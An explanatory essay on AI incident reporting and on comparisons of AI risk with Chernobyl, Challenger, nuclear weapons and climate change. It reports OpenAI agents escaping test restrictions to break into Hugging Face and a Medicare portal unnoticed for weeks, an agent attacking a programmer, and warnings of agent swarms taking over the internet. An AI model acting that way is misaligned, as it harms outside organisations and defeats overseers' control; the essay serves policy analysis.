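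Investigators may also take time to find out that AI was involved, or whose AI it was. Hugging Face knew by 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but not which model the agent used. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) records later corrections, including OpenAI's statement that its agents had also made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach sensibly regards dated corrections like these as normal and objects only when companies change their claims silently.

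People can also blame AI for failures it did not cause. After outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase, the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said that a contact in the technology industry suspected a superintelligence. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* attributes the outages to a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at the bank and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft. Neither officials nor the companies reported evidence of a malicious AI system. A government that had to decide within hours whether to declare an AI disaster could easily have missed OpenAI's role in July or wrongly blamed AI for the November outages.

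### Testing reporting rules on ten incidents

To limit the damage from an incident, regulators have to act before they fully understand its cause and harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines whether rules for reporting AI incidents would identify the serious ones. It covers the law as of April 2026, before OpenAI's agents reached either Hugging Face or the Medicare portal.

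They collected 27 possible considerations from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of older industries, and reduced them to eight criteria arranged as a flowchart. An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the incident belongs to an excluded field, such as military use. The assessor then considers how severe the harm is, whether it spreads across borders, whether it can be reversed, and whether a near miss has revealed a weakness that other systems share. Unusually, the assessor can judge small incidents with the same root cause as a group, and three kinds of event receive the highest rating even without confirmed harm: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a developer's loss of control.

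The flowchart has three possible results. "Escalate" means governments should coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. Gomez and colleagues applied the flowchart to ten documented incidents. For each one, they asked at which step the criteria would have triggered a response, and on what evidence. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

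| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Espionage with Claude Code; mass production of sexual deepfakes with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; two Russian disinformation campaigns |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed use of AI; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

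A case can be labelled "discard" even if it involved a lot of harm. The military systems were discarded because existing rules exempt military use, and the school shooting because AI could have detected the danger but did not help cause it.

Gomez and colleagues conclude that rules that require confirmed harm will detect some events too late or miss them. A developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon, but the deaths would occur somewhere else, perhaps months later, and the developer might never learn of them. The people who saw the victims would not know about the conversation with the model. International health rules avoid this problem for certain diseases, such as smallpox, by requiring countries to report even one case, whether or not anyone has died. According to Gomez and colleagues, the only trigger in California's law that doesn't require confirmed harm is a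 model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls.

The test also revealed harm that no single report would show. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour, and any one of them might seem a limited incident. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That harm has no beginning or end to report, and a rule that treated it as a permanent emergency would be useless. Gomez and colleagues propose that companies instead monitor the rate and report when it rises above an agreed limit, as banks do with losses from fraud. They accept that nobody yet has data reliable enough to set the normal level.

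These results are weaker evidence than the word "test" suggests. The people who wrote the criteria also chose the ten incidents and applied the criteria to them, and no independent panel had decided which incidents ought to escalate. How they judged severity is also hard to follow. They say the deepfakes and the psychological harm escalated because their combined severity was high enough, but neither reached the required level in any single category of harm, and the method has no rule for adding categories. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge cases differently. The conclusion about confirmed harm depends less on these judgements, because anyone can check it by reading when a legal duty begins.

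The Hugging Face break-in supports that conclusion. An OpenAI agent first gained unintended access to the internet on 26 May, 46 days before the main intrusion began on 11 July. A rule triggered by loss of control could have applied then, but one triggered by damage to another company could not have applied until July. However, an earlier trigger would have helped only if the OpenAI team that noticed some of the activity in late May had recognised what it was seeing and told someone with the authority to stop the tests. The people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI has since reported that its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach.

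In the Medicare case, OpenAI reported the incident to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent accessed the portal. Most of the delay came from failing to detect the access, which OpenAI says it discovered only in August. OpenAI then waited at least ten days to report it, and Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, took another five to inform the national cybersecurity centre. A strict reporting deadline could have shortened the delays after discovery, but not the time it took to discover the access.

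### How large an AI-enabled cyberattack could be

None of the 2026 incidents did damage on the scale of NotPetya, but people dispute whether the next ones could do far more. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that nobody had been harmed in the Hugging Face case, according to NDTV's *AI Swarm Could Take Over Internet In 6 To 12 Months*. But he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of computers that an attacker controls without their owners' knowledge. Amodei put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*.

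"Hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, which is 20 times the estimate for NotPetya. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched". In 2025, before Amodei's warning, Halstead argued that a forecast of hundreds of billions needs strong evidence, because the worst attack in decades cost $10 billion and most large ones cost far less. He also thought that breaking into the most important infrastructure would require AI close to human level in all areas.

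Some of the doubts raised in 2025 now look weaker. The security technologist Bruce Schneier said that year that early attempts to have AI break into a network on its own had produced results that "aren't great", though he expected them to improve. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Halstead's argument from past losses has held up better, because the 2026 incidents added almost nothing to those losses. Its weakness is that it relies on a record of attacks by people, who need time and skilled colleagues. If AI removes those limits, past losses may be a poor guide to future ones.

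The CrowdStrike outage gives a rough idea of what $200 billion would involve. It crashed 8.5 million computers and cost large American companies $5.4 billion. If costs rose in proportion to the number of machines, then

$200bn ÷ $5.4bn × 8.5 million computers ≈ 315 million computers.

An attack of that size would have to disable about 37 times as many machines as CrowdStrike did, or disable fewer for much longer. The number could be lower, because the $5.4 billion leaves out smaller companies and other countries, and because an attacker would try to prevent repairs. It could also be higher if many of the machines were home computers that nobody urgently needed. Microsoft put the affected machines at less than one per cent of all Windows machines, so an attack could conceivably reach 315 million. But CrowdStrike already had its software on every computer that crashed, while a swarm of agents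 would have to gain access to each system and keep it as security teams worldwide tried to remove them.

Others besides Amodei expect severe attacks. According to an Axios report cited in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (Pacifici, 2026), more than 100 companies, including Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare. Entrepreneur reports that many AI insiders expect a catastrophic event within a year, most likely a cyberattack that disrupts banking, the internet, or power and water. Companies that sell AI and security products have commercial reasons to make both seem powerful, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. It is still some evidence, because they can also see what unreleased models do.

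The evidence is better on how quickly AI finds flaws. *Who Pays?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Anthropic's claim that large technology companies using its Mythos model found previously unknown flaws five to ten times faster than before, and found more than 10,000 in the first month. CSIS adds that attackers need only one effective route to cause billions in damage. But the same discoveries let companies repair their software, so Schneier expects AI to favour defenders in the long run, though he finds the period before then "kind of scary". An attack that causes hundreds of billions in damage would most likely have to come in that period, before the repairs reach hospitals and water companies that update their systems slowly.

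Halstead's figures make billions in damage believable, since NotPetya caused that much without AI. Hundreds of billions would require an attack broader and more persistent than any so far. Amodei's claim is also about what a swarm could do by some time between March and September 2027, so a year without such an attack would not prove him wrong.

The difference matters much more for OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which begins at hundreds of billions of dollars, than for the state laws. If autonomous agents repeated NotPetya at its original size, the damage would be ten times the states' financial threshold. An attack that did far less financial damage but shut down hospitals could also qualify under those laws if it killed 51 people.

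## How Chernobyl and nuclear weapons are used as comparisons

When several prominent scientists predict an "AI Chernobyl", they mean a cyberattack that shuts down power stations or banks. Some people expect such a disaster to frighten governments into regulating AI, while AI executives fear that it would ruin their industry. Researchers who study organisations care more about the mistakes that lead up to an accident. Comparisons with nuclear weapons are mostly about how much attention AI deserves and who should control it.

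### A disaster that makes governments act

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, has at least twice described a conversation with the head of an AI company. In a podcast interview quoted in Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Russell says this chief executive expects governments not to intervene effectively until there is a Chernobyl-scale disaster. The executive sees such a disaster as the best case, the alternative being that governments stay out and a much bigger, perhaps irreversible catastrophe comes later.

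The account is second-hand. Russell has not named the executive, and no executive has publicly claimed the remark. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports an earlier version, from a summit in New Delhi, that closely matches the later one. But both come from Russell, so their agreement shows only that he tells the story consistently. Gilman, who conducted the podcast interview, concludes in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* that "the industry's own leadership" thinks regulation will probably require mass casualties, but one executive's private remark can't support that conclusion.

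Russell describes AI companies as stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would prefer that everyone stopped but loses out if it stops alone. A chief executive who paused until the company could control its systems would lose investors to a rival. The executive could therefore sincerely want a government to stop every company, and keep building until that happened.

An example with invented numbers illustrates why he might call a disaster the best case. Suppose unregulated AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and regulation would cut that to 2 per cent. With 8 billion people alive, regulation would prevent 0.08 × 8 billion = 640 million expected deaths. A disaster that killed 4,000 people and brought about the regulation would therefore prevent far more expected deaths than it caused.

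The argument works only if regulation is impossible without a disaster. If a government could pass the same rules anyway, the 4,000 deaths would achieve nothing. Russell mentions a case where officials acted early. According to Gilman, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model three days after release because of the cyberattack abilities it had shown in tests. The government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later, so the example shows that officials can act before anyone dies, but not that they will keep restrictions in place.

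Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told The Guardian in November 2026 that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," according to NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon*. He thinks the world could recover, and hopes the shock would make "world leaders other than Trump" pay attention. By "Chernobyl" he means an AI-enabled attack on power infrastructure, or an outage that disrupts the financial system for a week, according to Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027*.

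Hinton's use of the comparison is one of the clearer ones. His disaster would not need to kill thousands of people, so in that respect it is closer to the real Chernobyl, which caused few early deaths but enormous disruption, than to the popular image of it. By a Chernobyl he means an event that people recover from, which he distinguishes from his worst fear. When Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, asked him whether AI could exterminate humanity, he said there was "a significant chance of that".

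Hinton regards the Hugging Face break-in as AI's Three Mile Island, according to Clubic's *Et si le monde se portait mieux sans IA ?*. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a reactor core partly melted in 1979 without killing anyone, seven years before Chernobyl. The comparison overstates the break-in's financial damage, because the clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion. But it understates the failure of containment, since the containment building at Three Mile Island kept in almost all the radioactive material, whereas OpenAI's agents got past the restrictions meant to contain them. The order of the two nuclear accidents also can't be used to predict when a worse AI accident might happen, because Three Mile Island didn't lead to Chernobyl, which had a different kind of reactor in a different country.

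Hinton's forecast can be checked at the end of 2027, but only if the event is clear-cut. People would disagree about whether a three-day blackout in one region, after an attack carried out partly by AI, proved him right. Russell's version is even less precise. He told Gilman that an AI Chernobyl might be a cyberattack that takes down a national power grid or freezes a country's finances for weeks, or an engineered pathogen. He estimated that Chernobyl killed about 4,000 people and cost about a trillion dollars, and that Covid killed 20 million and cost 16 trillion dollars. By his figures, Covid killed 5,000 times as many people, so a label that covers both a Chernobyl and a pandemic gives readers very little idea of scale.

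### A disaster that ruins the industry

The Economist reported in March 2026 that AI executives were worried about a Chernobyl-style disaster involving their technology, according to Futurism. Futurism also quotes Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, who told The Guardian that the Hindenburg disaster had made the airship "a dead technology" and that AI runs a real risk of a similar moment. The Hindenburg, a German airship filled with hydrogen, caught fire in front of news cameras in New Jersey in 1937, and 36 people died.

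The best argument for this view is that customers can't judge whether a complicated technology is safe, so they have to trust the companies that make it. After a spectacular accident, they may stop trusting all of those companies, including ones that did nothing wrong. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, points out that Chernobyl affected attitudes to nuclear energy for many years. A careful AI company therefore has a selfish reason to want rules for its careless rivals.

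*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) revealed in October that at least some AI companies are planning for the aftermath of a disaster. According to Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident*, executives expect the public to turn on well-known leaders such as Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, and they want to be ready to brief Congress before angry lawmakers write new rules. OpenAI says its exercises do not treat any scenario as inevitable. The companies would be trying to protect their influence over the law as well as protect the public, so their planning is weak evidence about how likely a disaster is.

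Wooldridge's airship comparison probably overstates how easily AI could die out. Airships already had a competitor in the aeroplane, which Pan American began using to fly passengers across the Atlantic in 1939. Chernobyl is a better guide to what happens when people depend on a technology. The plant's three undamaged reactors went back into service after the explosion, and the last ran until December 2000 because Ukraine needed the electricity. Digital Trends notes that AI is already so embedded in the economy that strict limits could cause serious disruption. Many models are also free to download. A disaster could still destroy one company or one kind of product.

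Hinton and the executives therefore expect much the same public reaction, but Hinton hopes for it and the executives are trying to manage it.

### The mistakes that lead up to an accident

Chernobyl can also be useful to people who make no forecast. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some technologies make serious accidents inevitable because their parts interact in ways that operators can't foresee, and one failure triggers the next too quickly for anyone to stop it. In a 1996 study of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, another sociologist, Diane Vaughan, used the term "normalization of deviance" to explain why competent people stop noticing a danger. They gradually come to treat a breach of safety standards as normal because nothing bad has happened yet.

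After earlier flights, engineers had found erosion in the O-rings that sealed the shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers from the company that made the boosters warned that the seals might fail in the cold. By then the pressure to launch had reversed the burden of proof, so the engineers had to show that the flight was unsafe. Managers overruled them, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

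A short calculation shows why the earlier flights should have reassured nobody. *Challenger* was on the shuttle programme's 25th mission, after 24 successes. If every flight had a 4 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would be

0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38.

Even with a risk that no airline would accept, NASA would have had a better than one in three chance of a perfect safety record. Such a record is even weaker evidence of safety for AI, because each new model can do things the last one couldn't.

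In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) look for the same pattern in AI companies. They take four mechanisms from research on *Challenger* and other disasters, and add Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as cases.

| Mechanism | Earlier case | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's repeatedly delayed launch schedule | Competition between companies, and between the United States and China |
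| False assurance from past success | Shuttles that returned safely with eroded seals | Each release without a catastrophe makes the next one easier to approve |
| Structural secrecy, where information doesn't reach the people who need it | Operators at Three Mile Island who dealt with faults informally | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach those who decide on a release |
| Weak independent oversight | Boeing employees who did much of the regulator's certification work | Companies that write, test and enforce their own safety policies |

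Chernobyl fits well, though it is not one of their cases, because its control rods had a known but uncorrected fault and its regulator was weak.

The paper's most important claim is that a company can complete all its safety processes and still move towards disaster, because its standards gradually slip. This is a problem for laws such as California's, because a company that had slowly relaxed its own safety framework would still fully comply.

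The evidence for drift in AI is much weaker than the evidence for it at NASA. Barkett and colleagues chose three organisations that had failed, and they accept that such cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. Many organisations under pressure never have a major accident. It is also less clear what AI companies are drifting from. NASA's engineers had a design in which the seals were not supposed to erode, but AI has few standards that old or that precise. A company's own earlier promises may be the best substitute.

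OpenAI missed several warnings before its agents reached Hugging Face, which looks like drift. But afterwards, according to Clubic, it decided to train its models on stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet, which looks like learning. Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell the two apart over a longer period. Changes to companies' safety policies should follow new information about safety if the companies are learning, and competitors' moves if they are drifting. Researchers could test this with policies that are already public.

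What a company should do depends on whether Perrow's or Vaughan's explanation is right. If Vaughan is right, it would help to give safety staff the power to stop a release and to let employees report mistakes without punishment, as Barkett and colleagues recommend. If Perrow is right, good management will prevent some accidents but not the worst ones, and it would be safer to keep AI agents out of systems where a mistake can spread before anyone can intervene.

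### Nuclear weapons as a measure of importance

People were comparing AI with the atomic bomb well before the 2026 incidents. Fortune (2023) reported that the investor Warren Buffett had used Einstein's warning about the bomb to say that AI could change everything "except how men think and behave". Fortune (2026) reports that Russell and others apply Cold War ideas about an arms race to the competition between the United States and China. According to Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026), some researchers and safety advocates think humanity has not considered its own end so seriously since the invention of the bomb.

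The best-known comparison is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Aktuálně.cz's *Putin by neváhal. Nobelista varuje před "docela děsivými" riziky umělé inteligence* notes that Hinton was among the many scientists who signed it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed.

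The sentence is about priorities, so most objections to the nuclear comparison, such as that software is not radioactive, don't apply to it. People could sign it without believing that AI works like a warhead or a virus. A critic could still object that extinction from AI is too unlikely to rank with nuclear war, or that no policy would reduce the risk.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

A proposal to copy a nuclear institution depends much more on how similar the technologies are. Also in May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like the IAEA. This body would cover projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies deployed their models.

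The proposal is attractive because rival countries may accept limits on themselves if inspectors can confirm that others are keeping to the same limits. The IAEA does this partly by keeping accounts of nuclear material. It treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount from which a country might make a bomb, so a missing 25 kilograms is a clear warning. An AI inspector would have no such shortfall to look for, because someone who stole a model by copying its weights would leave the original in place.

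*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that try to learn from nuclear history. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, then checked their references for more. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance, engage properly with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations. She sorted the works into four problem areas.

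| Problem area | Nuclear precedent | A lesson that researchers draw |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | The Manhattan Project and the first plans for international control | Secrets leak, so safety research should not wait until the last moment |
| International security | Deterrence and the Cold War arms race | Closely matched competitors can be especially dangerous |
| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA and arms control treaties | Computer chips are easier to monitor than software |
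| Domestic safety rules | The regulation of nuclear power stations | Developers should show in advance that risks stay below a set limit |

The works also list many differences between the two technologies. AI is software with uses across the economy, whereas a nuclear weapon is a physical object with one purpose. Private companies lead AI research, and they move faster than an international body is likely to. Inspectors would struggle to verify what a program can do. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, while the bombing of Hiroshima left little doubt that the atomic bomb was dangerous.

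Even the comparison between chips and uranium has limits. Chips, like uranium, are physical, and a few suppliers dominate the production of advanced chips, so governments have some control over them. But chips don't emit radiation that would help inspectors find them, and once a model's weights have been released, controlling the chips that trained it doesn't stop people from using the model.

Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful despite these differences, partly because researchers can adapt concepts from nuclear strategy. Under mutual assured destruction, each superpower refrained from attacking because the other could still destroy it in return. Some researchers have proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which countries would refrain from seeking AI dominance because their rivals could sabotage the infrastructure they needed. Unlike nuclear retaliation, this sabotage would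 be a response to a research project rather than an attack, so a government would have to decide how much progress justified it.

Hatz also thinks failures are worth studying. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and one study in the review concludes that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Still, governments seriously discussed very ambitious ideas for a few years after the war, and Hatz believes this makes it easier to discuss similar ideas for AI.

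Her argument is convincing against anyone who thinks a long list of differences makes the comparison useless. But her standard for usefulness is low. If finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI also counts as a valuable lesson, almost any comparison will be useful. A stricter test is whether we can learn more from nuclear history than from the history of aviation or biotechnology, and we can't tell that from a review limited to works that chose the nuclear comparison. Several of those works also stress that there has been only one nuclear age. Nobody can rerun it to see whether the Baruch Plan would have worked with different terms.

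### Where the comparisons fit

Reactor accidents and nuclear weapons resemble AI in different respects, so it helps to compare them one feature at a time.

| Feature | Reactor accident | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | One plant | Military sites and delivery systems | Data centres, but one model can act in many countries at once |
| Visibility | Detectable at a great distance | Explosions are unmistakable | Can go unnoticed for weeks |
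| Measuring the harm | Instruments measure radiation, but later cancers are estimates | Blast damage and radiation | No common unit, and often no record |
| Copying | Someone has to build each reactor | Requires rare material | Almost free for anyone who has the weights |
| Operators | A few hundred plants | Nine states | A few leading developers and a vast number of users |
| Intent | An accident | Mostly deliberate use | Accident, misuse or a mixture |

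AI incidents can be much harder to detect than a nuclear accident. On 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion at Chernobyl and before the Soviet government had announced anything, alarms at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away, detected radioactive material from it. OpenAI took more than six weeks to discover that its own agent had entered the Australian Medicare portal, and no instrument in another country could have detected this. In some cases the public may never learn whether AI was involved. Futurism notes that after an American strike killed more than 160 people at an Iranian school, the US military refused to say whether it had used AI in the planning.

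Because AI models can be copied, they can be easier to repair than a reactor or more dangerous. After Chernobyl, engineers had to modify each of the other RBMK reactors separately. A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct a fault for every customer in one update. If people have already downloaded the model, the company can't make them install the correction, and some may want to keep the fault.

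A nuclear comparison can also mislead about intent. Chernobyl draws attention to engineers and managers, and nuclear war to governments and deterrence. Neither helps much in understanding the South Korean bank thefts, in which a criminal used ordinary AI products made by several companies. The Chernobyl comparison fits best when a company loses control of a system during its own tests, and the weapons comparison when rival states are deciding whether to trust one another.

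### What a severity scale for AI would need

Nuclear regulators have an agreed way to rank accidents, which people who talk about an "AI Chernobyl" lack. The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale in 1990. It runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident, with level 0 for events that don't affect safety. Each step up the scale means an event roughly ten times as severe. Chernobyl and the 2011 Fukushima accident are rated level 7, and Three Mile Island is rated level 5.

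A nuclear event can be rated for its effect on people and the environment, for damage to the barriers inside a plant, or for a failure of safety measures that did no harm. Events of the last kind can't be rated above level 3, however alarming they were. Three Mile Island was rated level 5 because its core was severely damaged, even though little radioactive material escaped.

For large releases, the scale uses a common unit. Different radioactive substances do different amounts of harm, so the rules convert them all into an equivalent amount of iodine-131. They multiply caesium-137, which stays in the environment much longer, by 40. Chernobyl released roughly 1.76 million terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 85,000 of caesium-137 (a terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second). Together these make

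1.76 million + 40 × 85,000 ≈ 5.2 million terabecquerels.

Level 7, the highest on the International Nuclear Event Scale, begins at a release equivalent to several tens of thousands of terabecquerels of iodine-131. Chernobyl released about 100 times that amount. Fukushima released several times less than Chernobyl but has the same rating.

An AI scale would need its own weights, like the 40 given to caesium. Someone would have to decide how many stolen medical records are as bad as one serious injury, or how a week without banks compares with ten deaths. Physics and medicine can help justify the caesium weight, but the AI weights would be mostly moral and political choices. Gomez and colleagues had the same problem with their flowchart.

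Near misses might be easier to rate. Ratings on the nuclear scale depend partly on which safety measures failed and which remained, and investigators could assess an AI system's restrictions and monitoring in the same way. The Hugging Face break-in might then reach level 2 or 3, because several restrictions failed but the harm was limited. The state laws on catastrophic risk provide no way to grade it. This approach would be harder to apply to AI, because nobody can yet be as confident about the measures that contain an AI agent as engineers are about what a reactor's barriers can withstand.

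The scale would also need someone to apply it and a rule for revising ratings. Japan first rated Fukushima at level 4, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 a month after the accident, as estimates of the radioactive release improved. The rating of an AI incident could need even more revision, because investigators may have to establish whether AI was involved. A first rating would have to be provisional, and it would be better if the company responsible did not make the final decision.

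## How climate change is used as a comparison

People who compare AI with climate change may be arguing that governments should take AI just as seriously, that it needs a scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), that it can do great harm without a single disaster, or that delay will make the problem worse. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, an international scientific panel could be worth having even if AI proved much less dangerous than climate change.

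### Which risk deserves more attention

In October 2023, a week before the British government's summit on AI safety, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the world must take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. Milmo (2023), in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*, reports that he was thinking of superintelligent systems and AI that helps people make biological weapons. The longer extract in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* reports that he did not consider the models of the time a risk, but thought the next few generations might be, once they could plan and remember.

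In Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (May 2023), Geoffrey Hinton says that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change, though he calls climate change a huge risk too. He adds that the remedy for climate change is known, which is to stop burning carbon, while for AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". That uncertainty is a good reason to fund research on AI risk, but a weaker reason to put AI ahead of climate change, since money may do more good on a problem that people already know how to solve.

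In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, an essay for the Australian Ethics Centre, Chatonsky (2026) complains that societies have identified two risks to civilisation but take only one seriously. The response to climate change includes the Paris Agreement, hundreds of billions of dollars in spending and compulsory disclosures by Australian listed companies, while the response to loss of control over AI consists of a few underfunded institutes and some voluntary commitments. Chatonsky, who invests in AI companies, accepts that climate change is the better established risk and that researchers dispute how likely an AI catastrophe is and how it would happen. His case depends on the worst AI outcome, which could arrive sooner than severe climate change and be harder to reverse.

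The gap in spending is less informative than it looks, because much of the climate money pays for wind farms and power lines, which people would need in some form anyway, while research on AI risk involves no equivalent purchase. Chatonsky also says that no mandatory safety testing exists, although European law already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them.

How the two risks rank depends mostly on a probability that nobody can measure. The World Health Organization's projection of 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 comes to about 5 million. An AI catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people alive today would cause as many expected deaths if its probability were

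5 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.0006, or about 1 in 1,600.

Chatonsky notes that Hinton puts the chance of extinction from AI within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. On that estimate, AI is at least 160 times worse than climate change. Someone who put the chance at 1 in 100,000 would consider climate change far worse. These estimates are so far apart that adding the deaths the projection leaves out would not settle which is worse. Hassabis's milder claim is easier to defend because it requires only that the risk from AI is too large to neglect.

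### A scientific panel for AI

Hassabis also wanted to start with a body like the IPCC, then build an AI safety equivalent of CERN, the European physics laboratory, and perhaps one day an auditor like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He conceded that none of these institutions was "directly applicable" to AI. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had also recently called for an IPCC-like body, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*.

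The IPCC reviews published research, and governments approve its summaries line by line, which makes it awkward for any of them to reject the findings later.

Two bodies now do similar work for AI, though without line-by-line approval. Yoshua Bengio chairs the first, the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* was the interim version, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The second is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created on 26 August 2025, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. Its 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, serve for three years.

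The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for the panel to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, with shorter briefs as needed. The panel may not cover military uses, so it must leave out autonomous weapons. Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, said at the launch of its first report that recommendations would make its work political and harm its ability to provide evidence. Because he has a role in both bodies, their agreement is slightly less impressive than agreement between two separate reviews would be.

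The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), released on 1 July, warns that AI capabilities are improving faster than anyone can measure or govern them, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its summary gives no number of deaths or dollars for "catastrophic". The report also describes an evidence dilemma, in which governments need evidence before they act, but it may be too late by the time that evidence exists. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

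The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said the members wrote the report in about a month and a half. At the launch, according to a United Nations transcript, she called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. The report is therefore a fairly safe guide to what experts from many countries accept, but a poor guide to how bad things could get, because the process tends to remove the claims they disagree about most.

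Chatonsky published his call for an "Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence" five days before this report. He does not mention the UN panel, but some of his proposals would still be new, including assessments perhaps every six months and shared facilities for testing models.

The United States objected to the UN panel. The US representative said the country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, the Inquirer reports. The panel has no authority over anyone, but American opposition could still limit its usefulness, because in 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters.

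In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a different kind of body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He asked the United States to set up a standards organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the American securities industry funds and a federal agency oversees. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests worked well, a model would have to pass them before a company could deploy it in the American market. The organisation could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that he hoped to have it running before the end of the year.

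| Body | What it examines | How often | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Published climate research | A full assessment every five to eight years | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Research on general-purpose AI and its risks | About once a year so far | None |
| UN panel on AI | Research on the benefits and risks of non-military AI | Yearly, with shorter briefs | None |
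| Hassabis's proposed US body | Unreleased frontier models | Before each release | None at first; later it could keep a model off the US market |

The new proposal does not mention climate change or the IPCC. It partly follows the order Hassabis gave in 2023, in which audits were to come after scientific reports, and such reports now exist. But it starts with one country instead of an international agreement, and he does not explain the change.

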